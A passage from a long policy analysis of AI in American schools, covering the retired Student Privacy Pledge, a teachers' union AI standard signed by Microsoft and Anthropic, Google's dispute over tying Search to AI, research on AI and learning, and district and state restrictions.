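The Pledge may have done some good despite these cases. Some companies may have improved their practices before signing, and even a careful company can suffer a breach. But the Forum could only remove a company from a list. It could not recover stolen records or end PowerSchool's contracts with districts. Similarly, the Academy could expel Microsoft from the Standard, but that would not remove Microsoft's products from classrooms.

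### Why the Pledge ended

The Forum retired the Pledge on 25 April 2025 because it thought the Pledge had served its purpose. More than 40 states had passed student privacy laws that applied to suppliers whether or not they had signed, and many of those laws required more than the Pledge did. John Verdi, the Forum's senior vice president for policy, told Mollenkamp that the Pledge was not written with AI in mind and that it made more sense to write AI rules from scratch.

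Dozens of states passed student privacy laws while the Pledge was in force, which is some reassurance for anyone who shares Golin's fear that legislators will treat the Standard as an excuse to do nothing. The Pledge probably doesn't deserve much credit for those laws, since California had enacted the one that many other states copied about a week before the Pledge launched. Congress passed no comparable law during the Pledge's ten years.

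Clarence Okoh, a senior attorney at Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology, complained that none of the recent state frameworks on AI mentioned police use of the technology to monitor and discipline pupils. The Standard does not fill that gap, because it allows a company to share Covered Data to comply with the law or to ensure the safety of minors.

Although the Pledge has ended, companies remain bound by it for data they collected while they were signatories, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A school whose older data are stored on Microsoft's systems may therefore benefit from the 2014 promises as well as the 2026 ones, though it would need a regulator to enforce the 2014 promises.

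### The White House pledge of 2025

About two months after the Forum retired the Pledge, the White House announced a different one, the Pledge to America's Youth. More than 60 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, signed it in June 2025, promising to support AI education over the next four years with resources such as funding, teaching materials, technology and training. This pledge led Vance to ask for "fewer pledges and more proactive action".

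The signatories promised to bring more AI into education and accepted no new limits on what they could do with pupils' data. A company could have kept its promise while training its models on every essay pupils typed into its products. The pledge also didn't set an amount each company had to give, so it would be difficult to show that any of them had broken it.

### What is different about the Standard

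By signing the Standard, Smith accepted specific duties to a named party. A district that adopts the Standard can sue Microsoft itself, whereas a district that caught a company breaking the 2014 Pledge could only complain to a regulator. The industry and a nonprofit it helps fund wrote the Pledge, while a teachers' union created the Standard and had to bargain with Microsoft over it.

Each company still decides whether to take part and can leave when it likes, and the body that oversees the promises still accepts money from companies that make them. Regulators still don't routinely inspect what the companies do.

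The Standard could also give schools the kind of false assurance that EFF saw in the Pledge. The National Academy for AI Instruction calls the Standard "a seal of excellence", and an administrator might assume that Microsoft's seal already protects her students, but the Standard gives her district no contractual rights until the district opts in. When the Forum retired the Pledge, it reminded schools that their duty to vet suppliers had "always been more than checking for a pledge".

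### Anthropic has signed and OpenAI has not

Anthropic's adoption of the Standard took effect on 10 November 2026, the day the unions announced it. The National Academy for AI Instruction's agreement with Anthropic has the same definitions and two-year term as Microsoft's, but the two companies seem to apply the Standard differently. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026), which draws on the AFT's announcement, reports that the terms apply "automatically" to existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers. That would help explain the union's reference to "thousands" of schools.

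Pupils will probably notice little difference from the agreement. Only adults may use Claude for Teachers, which Anthropic launched in July and offers free to verified school educators. Anthropic had already promised never to train its models on teachers' conversations with it, and its K-12 terms bar training on customers' content. The agreement therefore mainly strengthens the protection of what teachers enter about their pupils, for example by also barring Anthropic from using it to benchmark a model.

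Free accounts may create another gap. A teacher can sign up for Claude for Teachers without her district buying anything, so the district may have no contract to which the new terms could apply or which it could enforce. She would still have Anthropic's ordinary promises.

OpenAI does not appear to have signed. Keierleber's article of 2 December mentions an agreement with Anthropic but none with OpenAI. At the September briefing, Weingarten said the union was still negotiating with both companies and wanted the terms to become "an industry standard", according to Education Week (2026). Anthropic's agreement followed about nine weeks later.

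OpenAI launched a product for this market, ChatGPT for Teachers, in November 2025, as Education Week noted. The Standard was evidently written with the company in mind, because it uses one of OpenAI's services as its example of a system that does not store prompts or responses. But even if OpenAI signs, the Standard will almost certainly still not cover the version of ChatGPT that teenagers use at home, since that is a general-purpose product used without a school agreement.

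### Google ties its search engine to AI

Google, the leading supplier of technology to American schools, had not signed by early December either. It was in a public dispute with district leaders and politicians over whether schools could refuse its AI.

The dispute began on 3 November 2026, when Google announced new controls for pupils' accounts. It planned to switch off Search, the Gemini chatbot and two other Gemini products by default and let school administrators turn them on, according to EconoTimes' *Google Makes Search and Gemini Products Opt-In for K-12 Accounts* (2026). Google gave no date for the change. It had turned Gemini on for many pupils in August, so cautious districts might well have wanted the new default.

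The anger arose because Google required schools to opt in to its AI tools to keep Search. Chris Phillips, Google's vice president for education, told the *New York Times* that "Search and AI are deeply integrated". Bot Mutiny's *Google K-12 Plan Tying Search to AI Opt-In Draws Backlash, TechCrunch Reports* (2026) recounts that pupils at schools that did not opt in would see a message that search was unavailable.

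Senator Bernie Sanders used the word "extortion" to describe Google's plan to end search access for schools that block its AI tools. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said the plan showed the danger of letting "an unregulated monopolist" control an essential service. New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was among those who accused Google of pressuring schools to use AI, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026). Senator Ed Markey said the company had put schools in an "impossible position", according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026).

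Google replied that the changes gave schools "more choice, not less". It then clarified that a school could turn off the Gemini chatbot and keep Search, but that the AI-generated features inside Search would remain, according to *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026). A district that kept Search therefore could not stop a pupil who looked up the causes of the Civil War from seeing an answer written by AI.

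Google's reply is fair about the chatbot, which schools can turn on or off separately, but less convincing about Search. Keierleber reports that Los Angeles school officials quietly disabled the AI summaries in Google's search results on school devices. That suggests Search can technically show pupils the links without the summaries, although Google may not allow it once the new policy takes effect.

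A critic of education technology quoted in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access* (Rogelberg, 2026) said that Google was trying to "force people to use AI" for business reasons and that they could see no educational purpose in it. Ten days after the announcement, parents and educators were still wondering about the company's motives, according to *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (LAist, 2026). Google may find it expensive to maintain an AI-free version of Search for a small group of users. It also has an obvious interest in making pupils familiar with its AI products before they are old enough to choose their own.

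Districts could use another search engine. In a blog post for educators, *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, Ross (2026) points out that districts would have to check each alternative's AI features, privacy practices and compatibility with their other systems. DuckDuckGo lets users turn off AI answers, but a district would have to make sure they stayed off on every pupil's device.

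The dispute escalated on 1 December, when a group of 39 Democrats led by Representatives Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal asked for a federal investigation, according to Townhall's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026). Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026) reported that they wrote to the Justice Department and the FTC about both competition and student safety. The letter does not oblige either agency to act.

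On the same day, parents from eight states sued Google. They want a court to order the company to "eliminate" Gemini from its education products, according to Education Week's *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026). This goes much further than the complaint about Search, because a win would remove Gemini even from schools that chose to use it.

The competition complaint may depend on whether AI summaries count as a separate product from Search. Antitrust law sometimes bars a company that dominates one market from making customers take a second product. If the summaries are part of Search, there is no second product. Microsoft made a similar argument after it built its web browser into Windows, and in 2001 a federal appeals court ruled that judges should weigh the benefits of such integration against the harm to competition. Google could base its defence on Phillips's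 remark that Search and AI are "deeply integrated".

### Does every large company have to sign?

Taken literally, Golin's claim is too strong. If a district adopts the Standard, Microsoft's duty not to train a model on a pupil's essay doesn't depend on what Google does. But he is right about the pupil's day as a whole. She might plan the essay in Microsoft's Study and Learn, hand it in through Google Classroom and get feedback from a startup's tool. The Standard would protect her only while she used Study and Learn.

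He was also right to single out Google, because its signature would extend the terms to more classrooms than any other company's. But Google's signature would not have prevented the November dispute. The Standard excludes search products by name, so Google could sign it and still insist on AI summaries. Principle 4 would require Google to let schools disable its educational AI products, including by age and grade, but the Standard does not prevent a company from withdrawing an excluded product, such as a search engine, from schools that do so.

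The history of the Pledge is a stronger reason to doubt that more signatures would be enough. Google, Microsoft and almost 500 others signed it, so it had nearly the coverage that Golin now wants. It still left out general-purpose products, and the regulators who could have enforced it seldom did so publicly. The rarity of public enforcement is also a problem for Golin's proposal, since he wants attorneys general to enforce the rules. A new law would give them clearer duties to enforce than the Pledge did, but they would still have to find violations and decide to spend money on a case.

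It is also hard for a voluntary scheme to be both strict and widely adopted. The Pledge attracted hundreds of companies partly because it required little beyond existing law. The Standard requires several outside certifications and a penetration test every year. Microsoft and Google can easily afford these, but a startup with ten employees may not be able to, so the makers of many of the smaller products that worry Golin would probably not adopt it.

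Large districts could push more suppliers to sign by refusing to buy from those that haven't. That would probably work on a startup that needs the sale, if it could meet the terms. It would be much harder to use against Google, whose software many schools rely on every day. A law could bind both Google and the startups, but legislators would have to decide whether to exempt small companies from the expensive requirements or accept that some would leave the school market.

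## Do the commitments address learning and well-being?

A pupil could learn less because of the software even if every company signed and obeyed the Standard. If a chatbot writes her essay, she misses the practice whether or not the company later trains a model on the essay. Kelly Clancy and Josh Golin share this objection. Golin also fears that a good privacy agreement will persuade schools to use products that nobody has shown to be useful.

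The objection is stronger on learning than on well-being. The Standard includes several real protections for children's well-being but doesn't require evidence that a product helps them learn. Some such evidence exists, contrary to Golin's claim, but little of it comes from American schools.

### Protections for well-being

Most of these protections are in Principle 4. The National Academy for AI Instruction's text bars Microsoft from offering school users companion-style features designed to foster emotional attachment or dependency, simulate friendship or encourage them to disclose sensitive information. A chatbot that told a student it had missed her over the weekend would clearly break this rule. The text also bars Microsoft from using such features to keep students engaged "for longer than the learning task requires".

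Other cases are harder because the ban depends on what a feature is designed to do. A child can become attached to a patient, friendly tutor that nobody designed to be a friend, and the Standard does not require Microsoft to look for signs of this. Microsoft has promised not to offer companions, but it advertises Study and Learn as an "AI-powered learning companion". The word is an odd choice, though it probably doesn't break the ban, since the agent's stated purpose is to help students understand concepts and practise skills.

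The limit on engagement also depends on the task. If a teacher sets a two-hour reading exercise on a screen, the limit allows the software to keep the class busy for that long.

Microsoft must also evaluate how well it reduces the risks from content about self-harm, suicide, sex, abuse and violence, including its crisis protocols. The Standard sets no minimum result for these evaluations. It also doesn't specify what a product must do if a pupil writes that she wants to die, such as whether it must alert an adult at her school. A district should ask Microsoft about this before pupils start using the product.

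Some AI features can act for a student, for example by sending a message or handing in work. Schools must be able to switch these off for students. Features whose actions have real consequences outside Microsoft's own systems must be off until an administrator enables them. An agent that handed in homework through Microsoft's assignment software might not be off by default, because the action would stay inside Microsoft's systems. The school would probably still have to approve it, since a later sentence allows "any such capability" only with the customer's explicit approval, limited permissions, human oversight and complete audit logs.

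Schools must also be able to turn products on or off by grade, age and type of use, with tighter settings for children under 13. A district could keep AI out of its elementary schools, as Weingarten wants, and still use it in high schools. But the Standard does not recommend a minimum age. Gecker reports Golin's complaint that the agreement avoids the question of when to introduce AI to children, and Golin is right that it leaves that decision to each district.

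### What the Academy will teach educators to avoid

The Academy has also promised to teach educators that they cannot use AI for certain purposes, with "no exceptions":

- grading work without a person checking the marks
- deciding or recommending discipline by analysing how a student or educator behaves
- deciding automatically which courses or ability groups students join, or whom to refer for special education
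- assessing anyone's emotional or psychological state
- watching students or educators to predict what they will do

These are lessons for teachers, and Microsoft does not have to enforce them in its software. American public schools employ over three million teachers, several times as many as the Academy hopes to train, so most may never take the course. A teacher who took the course and ignored it would not break the Standard, which places no obligations on schools. A district that wants these rules to bind its staff has to put them in its own policy.

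Principle 4 does set one related limit on products, which must allow for "meaningful human review or prior approval" of AI decisions. A grading tool could meet that condition by showing a teacher 30 suggested marks beside the essays, with a button to accept them all. If she accepted them without reading anything, her pupils would get the automated grading that the Academy tells teachers to avoid, and Microsoft would still have a good argument that it had complied.

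### No clause requires evidence of learning

None of the ten principles requires a company to show that its product helps pupils learn. Principle 8 comes closest, with its tests on different groups of students, but those tests measure fairness, so a tool that held back learning equally in every group would pass them.

The Academy may also ask for documents that include "aggregated performance data". The Standard doesn't define performance, so Microsoft could presumably supply figures on accuracy or speed. The researchers who carry out the equity study could measure learning, but they don't have to.

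The privacy terms may even make evidence harder to collect. They ban the use of Covered Data for research, so Microsoft's staff cannot study pupils' conversations with Study and Learn to find out who asks for explanations and who asks for finished answers. The ban is reasonable because it keeps children from becoming research subjects without their knowledge. A district owns the data and could study them itself or with a university, though a small district would probably need outside money.

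### Can privacy terms be mistaken for approval?

Golin told reporters he hoped the agreement would not "fool schools into thinking that GenAI products are safe and effective", according to Common Dreams. The Standard's preamble gives him some reason to worry. It calls the Standard a public commitment to children's "safety, privacy, and well-being", and says a company that signs has met the Academy's highest standards for "education-centered artificial intelligence".

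A busy principal reading this could easily assume that someone had checked whether the products teach well, especially since the endorsement comes from a teachers' union. Shoppers make a similar mistake when they take an organic label, which is about farming methods, as proof that a biscuit is healthy.

The union's leaders also support restrictions on student-facing AI, which should reduce the risk. The two dozen districts that have expressed interest in the terms already have contracts with Microsoft, so the Standard would add protections to products they already license. Golin has not cited a school that started using AI because of the agreement.

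It is too early to dismiss his concern, though. The Academy could make the mistake much less likely by adding one sentence to the preamble explaining that the Standard does not assess whether a product helps children learn.

### Is there "no evidence" that AI helps children learn?

Golin also claimed in that statement that "no evidence" shows AI teaches children well, and that evidence of harm is growing. The best place to test both claims is *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a November review by SCALE, an education research initiative at Stanford University. Keierleber links to the review when reporting that parents find the benefits of AI unclear.

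In their review, Walker, Fesler and colleagues drew on a repository of 1,686 papers and found 52 with strong causal evidence, meaning that the studies' designs could show whether AI changed results. Of these, 42 examined tools that students use, but only five of the 42 took place in American schools.

The reviewers concluded that students probably learn more when they ask AI to help them understand something new than when they have it do the work. Neither use helped consistently, and no study showed long-term gains. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* cites a similar finding from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Students often produce better work with AI, but the improvement tends to disappear, and sometimes reverses, once they lose access.

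One of the strongest favourable results comes from a randomised trial that Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI ran in Sierra Leone with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, teachers used Gemini's Guided Learning mode in half of their maths lessons. Pupils worked in pairs towards objectives their teacher had set, and the class discussed the work. These pupils scored 0.258 standard deviations higher in maths than those who had ordinary lessons, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. Pupils who were already good at maths gained more than others. Google has an interest in the result.

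Some evidence from the United States is also favourable. The review includes a study of 2,045 sixth graders, some of whom used Coursemojo, a program that asks questions and gives feedback during reading and writing lessons. The Coursemojo users scored about eight points higher on Tennessee's English test than pupils who had standard lessons. The researchers did not assign pupils at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

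Every paper in the review appeared by the end of June 2026, so Golin's "no evidence" was already wrong when he spoke in September. His claim about harm has better support. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), about 1,000 high school pupils in Türkiye practised maths over four 90-minute sessions. Pupils with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better during practice but then scored 17% lower on an exam without AI than pupils who had never had it. Another group used a version that gave hints from teachers instead of answers. As Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) point out in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, this largely removed the harm but produced no gain over practising without AI.

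A study of ALEKS, an American maths platform, is closer to what parents worry about because nobody gave the students a chatbot. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) compared text problems, which students can easily paste into ChatGPT, with graph problems, which they can't. After ChatGPT's release, older students spent less time on text problems when unsupervised. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering a text problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. The study could not observe who had used ChatGPT, but it is hard to think of another explanation that would affect only the easily pasted problems.

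### Two trials in Tennessee

The best trials of AI tutors in American schools found small benefits and no sign of disaster. *One Click Away*, by Oreopoulos and Low, reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. The trial randomly assigned pupils in remedial maths sessions to use Khan Academy, an online learning site whose AI tutor, Khanmigo, was set to coach instead of giving answers. The comparison group used other digital maths programs and had small-group lessons with a teacher, according to the education news site Chalkbeat.

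Pupils assigned to Khan Academy gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average pupil up about three percentile places. Khan Academy has produced similar gains without AI, so its AI tutor may have added very little. The median pupil messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Many messages were just an answer or a click on a suggested prompt.

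Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tried to solve this problem in a second trial, with more than 6,000 middle school pupils around Chattanooga. All used the same maths platform, but only some had its AI tutor. The researchers also required some pupils to get three answers in a row right before moving on, which gave them a reason to seek help. On a type of question they had practised, pupils with both the tutor and this rule scored about three percentage points higher a week later than pupils with the rule alone. This difference was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no difference on material they had not practised.

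Golin could therefore fairly argue that AI tutors have added little to ordinary educational software in American schools, and that unrestricted chatbots can do harm.

### Microsoft's own study

Justin Spelhaug warned about casual use of AI without teachers' oversight, but defended AI that helps pupils explore and contextualise what they are studying. Keierleber links that defence to a study by Cambridge University Press & Assessment and Microsoft Research, though the study's main result favours taking notes.

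*Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory* (Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven English schools. Each pupil studied two short history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban missile crisis, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Every pupil studied one passage with only a chatbot. For the other, some only took notes and the rest took notes and used the chatbot. They took an unannounced test three days later.

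The researchers analysed results from 344 pupils. Those who took notes remembered more, scoring 10.8 out of 20 on factual questions, against 8.8 with the chatbot. The researchers put the advantage of notes at 0.44 for retention and 0.38 for comprehension, measured as the average difference relative to how much that difference varied between pupils. Adding notes to the chatbot helped much less, with effects of 0.13 and 0.14.

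Pupils were poor judges of what helped them. In the group that compared the two methods directly, 42% preferred the chatbot and 27% preferred notes, and on average they rated the chatbot more helpful. A school that relied on pupils' opinions could easily choose the less effective method.

*Cambridge Futures of Education Research*, from Cambridge University Press & Assessment, summarises the study as evidence that notes remain critical, but that chatbots could help students "clarify, explore, and contextualise" what they are learning. Spelhaug's claim resembles the second point. The evidence for that point is mainly what pupils asked the chatbot and what they said about it. The test scores do not show that exploring a topic with the chatbot improved learning.

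Pupils in the study got instructions on active reading, watched a demonstration and worked under adult supervision, which made this more than casual use. But the adult answered only technical and procedural questions, so the study didn't test a lesson in which a teacher helps pupils use AI.

Kreijkes and colleagues had no group that only read the passages, so they can't tell whether using the chatbot was worse than plain reading or just less useful than taking notes. They also used GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than today's models. A newer chatbot would probably explain apartheid better, but it would also be better at doing pupils' thinking for them. Microsoft deserves some credit for the study, since eight of the twelve authors worked at its research division and the main finding does little to help it sell AI to schools.

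### How well do the studies support guided use?

Other research gives Spelhaug better support. Pupils learned more in Sierra Leone, where teachers planned the lessons, and less in Türkiye, where pupils had unrestricted access to GPT-4. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) also report gains from instructor-designed AI in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*.

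AI tutoring with human supervision also did well in a British trial of 165 secondary pupils, where tutors checked every message from Google's LearnLM before a pupil saw it. Stanford SCALE's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* reports that these pupils got 66% of problems right on later, harder topics, compared with 61% for pupils with human tutors alone and 56% for those given fixed hints. But a teacher in an ordinary classroom of 30 pupils can't check every message.

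In a trial in Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied after-school English classes in which teachers guided pupils' use of Microsoft Copilot. Pupils gained about 0.3 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. They also got extra hours of teaching, so it is unclear how much Copilot contributed. Copilot is also a general-purpose product that the Standard probably doesn't cover. Going by the summaries in Walker and colleagues' review, none of its 52 papers tested Study and Learn, Teach or Learning Zone.

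These studies differ in age group, subject and software, so they can't show that guidance made the difference. Students sometimes do well without guidance. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Students who could use ChatGPT however they liked scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and 0.21 higher a week later.

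Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it to explain things. About 9% mainly had it write for them, and their essays were better that day but no better a week later, when they had to write without it. Contractor and Reyes did not assign students to these uses, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The undergraduates were also paid based on performance, so a 12-year-old with homework to finish has less reason than they did to ask for an explanation instead of the answer.

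Software designed for education does not guarantee better results. A trial with 241 German pupils in grades 7 to 9 found no significant difference in learning between standard ChatGPT and versions with added prompts about motivation or study strategies. In another trial, American college students learned more from a chatbot that gave answers and explanations immediately than from one that began with hints. Study and Learn coaches students with hints, so Microsoft shouldn't assume that they will learn more from it than from Copilot Chat.

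Teachers can also rely on AI too much. Sungu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot to some of the 193 teachers in a one-semester trial in Türkiye. These teachers used it mainly to create materials, which they barely revised. Their pupils became less motivated and less confident, even though nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among pupils whose teachers had been less effective before the trial. This should worry districts that plan to use Teach, Microsoft's tool for preparing lessons.

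Spelhaug is probably right that how schools use AI matters more than whether they have it. But he argues that schools can use AI well only if teachers oversee it, and the Standard doesn't require a teacher to supervise pupils' ordinary conversations with Study and Learn. A district that accepts his argument would have to write that rule itself and give teachers time to follow it.

### Evidence on well-being

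Schools have much less evidence about well-being than about learning. Walker and colleagues found little evidence on how routine use of AI for schoolwork affects students socially or emotionally. Most existing studies look at apps built to support well-being. In a six-week trial with 486 American undergraduates, one such app improved resilience and social connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

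Another trial found that discussing personal dilemmas with an AI companion for two weeks made university students feel more confident in social situations. This isn't a good reason to drop the companion ban in schools, because the participants were not schoolchildren and two weeks is too short to find out whether people become dependent. The ban is a sensible precaution, though researchers have not yet established how much harm it prevents.

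Neither Clancy nor Microsoft can point to strong evidence on whether classroom AI damages children's well-being. Districts could start to gather this evidence themselves. Walker and colleagues suggest that schools judge particular tools by whether students do better on later independent work, and that they consider motivation as well as learning. A district could give Study and Learn to half of its ninth-grade English classes, chosen at random, for one term. It could then ask students in every class to write an essay without AI and answer a short survey about their confidence and interest in the subject.

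## How do the critics' demands relate to bans and restrictions on AI in schools?

A district that wants evidence before children use AI can switch the software off while it waits. New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest districts in the United States, did this in September 2026, a week before Microsoft and the unions announced the Standard. The bans Keierleber describes are in these two districts, though he places the company's commitments amid "nationwide efforts to ban AI in schools". State legislators have mostly written rules on how schools use AI, and no state appears to have banned pupils from using it altogether.

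### New York City

On 2 September, New York City mayor Zohran Mamdani and schools chancellor Kamar Samuels announced a moratorium on student-facing generative AI for the 2026–27 school year. It covers 2-K, the city's programme for two-year-olds, through eighth grade. Those grades have nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the school system, according to the Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026).

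In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, Samuels ends the moratorium at eighth grade and allows "limited, guided use" in grades 9 to 12. Keierleber's account of the moratorium is consistent with this, mentioning only elementary and middle schools, but Sparks wrote that the ban covered "most high schools".

But the limits on high schools are tight enough to explain Sparks's wording. The city has approved five pilots, with at most 50,000 students in total and five classes per school. If 600,000 children are two-thirds of the system, there are about 300,000 high school students, and at least five in six of them will be outside the pilots. Some of those outside may use AI under supervision in career courses. Hidalgo (2026), in *NYC's DOE AI Ban?*, reports that the city also blocks ChatGPT and Claude in every grade. The city bans companion chatbots for everyone.

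The pilot tools do much less than a general chatbot. Students use Quill to practise close reading for no more than 15 minutes a week, and Edia coaches them through maths problems for up to 20. The other three tools are Brisk Teaching, Playlab and Intel AI-Ready Schools. None of the five comes from Microsoft or Anthropic, the only companies known to have adopted the Standard, so the protection of students' data depends on the city's own contracts and state law.

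The moratorium exempts assistive technology in a disabled pupil's legal plan and the tools English learners need. Teachers may still use approved AI to plan lessons and handle routine tasks, but not to grade work, monitor behaviour or decide which pupils move up a grade.

Officials are also switching off the AI features of about 38 programs that schools already use. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that the city will drop any program whose AI it cannot disconnect. One of the affected products is Amira Learning, an AI-powered literacy tool. But the moratorium covers only generative AI, so reading tests that score children with an older kind of AI might remain in use, even though Kelly Clancy's campaign began with AI-powered reading assessments.

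Mamdani argued that children need to develop skills alongside their classmates, build relationships with teachers and work through hard problems on their own. He also said that families deserve to know that technology companies won't mine their data. He had "yet to see a study" showing benefits in elementary or middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stand to profit, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026). The closest thing to a counterexample is the Tennessee trials of AI tutors in middle schools, where the gains were small.

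New York City may not learn much from its year without AI. A Technology in Schools Coalition of students, parents, educators, officials and others will deliver its recommendations in April 2027, before the school year ends. City officials have admitted that they have little hard data on how much AI schools were using, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Nobody will know with much confidence whether removing AI helped, because the city lacks that baseline and every child through eighth grade is under the same ban. The high school pilots could produce better evidence if the city compared them with similar classes that don't use the tools.

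### Los Angeles

Later on 2 September, Los Angeles Unified disclosed a broader restriction. The district blocks generative AI on its laptops and tablets for all of its estimated 378,000 students, according to Dale's *LAUSD students barred from AI use*. Filtering software stops students from opening any website or app it categorises as an AI tool. The block also works on students' own computers if they sign in with their district accounts, but they can still use chatbots on their phones to do homework.

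Students aged 13 and over could previously use approved tools after completing a lesson on digital citizenship. The district told K-12 Dive that the new restrictions would last for the 2026–27 school year while it reviewed safeguards and the use of AI in teaching. A school board committee will recommend a longer-term policy by the end of that year. The committee next meets on 9 December, and its last scheduled meeting is on 7 April 2027.

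The announcement surprised parents and even the committee's chair, Kelly Gonez, who said she substantially agreed with it. The district later said it had restricted access since the start of the school year, according to *AI restrictions spread as K-12 school year begins* (Wickham, 2026). It had apparently blocked the tools before telling most of the people affected. Since the restriction surprised board members, staff seem to have imposed it without a board vote and could presumably lift it the same way.

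Both districts have reversed a ban before. Los Angeles blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York City did in January 2023, but within months both were moving towards more permissive policies. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, expects organised opposition if the districts reverse a ban again. That seems right, because the New York campaigns that pressed for the current ban did not exist in 2023.

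Chicago may be the next district to restrict AI. Walker (2026) reports in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* that candidates for the city's school board have been signing a pledge calling for a three-year moratorium on generative AI. But the pledge does not bind the district, and the newly elected board does not take office until January 2027.

### State laws and bills

State activity looks large when measured by the number of bills. New Mexico Legislature's *AI in K-12 Education* (2026), a policy brief from May, counted 134 bills on AI in education in 31 states this year, and 24 states that had enacted AI laws or resolutions since 2025. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers AI in classroom instruction, listed 71 bills in 27 states by 10 June.

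Few of these bills would keep AI away from students. According to The Learning Agency's *State AI Bills to Watch in 2026*, no proposal would fully ban AI in classrooms, though a few would limit students' access. In August, probably after that review was written, New York state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill that comes closest to a ban. Gould (2026) reports in *Make classrooms analog again?* that it would ban chatbots and generative AI in class, along with social media and gaming. It would also make elementary schools largely screen-free. Assemblymember Robert Carroll, who sits on the panel advising New York City, says he has introduced legislation similar to the city's moratorium.

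Two other proposals protect teachers' jobs more than they restrict pupils' software. The Post-Journal's *Bans on robot teachers introduced* (2026) describes a New York bill prompted by one district's plan to use a humanoid robot in class. A New Jersey bill would require public school employees to be human, according to News 12 New Jersey's *NJ bill would prohibit AI from replacing teachers in public school classrooms* (2026). The New Jersey bill probably wouldn't apply to a chatbot that coaches a pupil through an essay, because the chatbot is not an employee.

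Utah has gone further than most states that have passed laws. It bars schools from using AI to grade students' work or make high-stakes decisions about their learning, as Klein reports. This is probably the law listed as the Classroom Technology Amendments in the *AI Law Center* (2026), a tracker run by the law firm Orrick. Idaho's law instead orders the state education department to write a framework for integrating generative AI into classrooms, according to Idaho Education News' *The genie's out of the bottle*. The governor signed it on 19 March (Idaho Legislature, 2026).

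Other bills deal with data or with who makes decisions. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, lists a California bill against training AI on student data and proposals in Oklahoma and Maryland that would require human oversight. Taylor and Denning (2026) report in *Putting guardrails on AI in education. Bipartisan support for NC legislation* that North Carolina legislators from both parties supported a bill that would require schools to teach about AI and set ethical limits on its use.

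| State | Measure | Pupils covered | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Gounardes bill: no chatbots or generative AI in class, and less screen time | Kindergarten to grade 12, with an exemption for disabled pupils who need devices | Proposed | August 2026 |
| New York | Carroll bill: similar to the city's moratorium | Probably younger grades | Proposed | By September 2026 |
| New York | S.10671: limits on robot teachers | Pupils in district and charter schools | Proposed | August 2026 |
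| New Jersey | School employees must be human | Public school pupils, indirectly | Proposed | September 2026 |
| Utah | No AI grading or high-stakes decisions; limits on screen time | Public school pupils, with the tightest screen limits in early grades | Law | 2026 |
| Idaho | S1227: statewide framework for using AI | Public school pupils | Law | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| California | AB 1159: no AI training on student data | Pupils whose data suppliers hold | Bill when MultiState listed it | April 2026 |
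| Oklahoma and Maryland | Human oversight of AI; no high-stakes decisions by AI | Pupils subject to those decisions | Bills when MultiState listed them | April 2026 |
| North Carolina | Teaching about AI and ethical limits | Public school pupils | Bill with bipartisan support | June 2026 |

None of these measures dates from December. Most legislatures reconvene in January, so the lack of new measures in December is a poor predictor of what they will do in 2027. New York's legislative term ends with the year, so the sponsors of its three bills will have to reintroduce them.

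State officials have mostly given schools advice rather than orders. More than 35 states have published guidance on AI in education. California's schools superintendent, Thurmond, told districts in July that compliance with the state's model AI policy "is not mandatory". Wickham's account of school restrictions includes two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, but those concern safeguards and auditors for AI in general.

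Legislators have also introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). The bills are not specifically about schools, but some could protect children who use consumer chatbots at home, which neither the Standard nor a school ban can do.

### Could Washington block these restrictions?

President Trump has joined the AI industry in pushing to stop states from passing their own AI rules, Common Dreams reported in September. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy, and directing advisers to draft a federal law to override them. The draft was not to override state laws on child safety or on a state's own purchase and use of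 AI.

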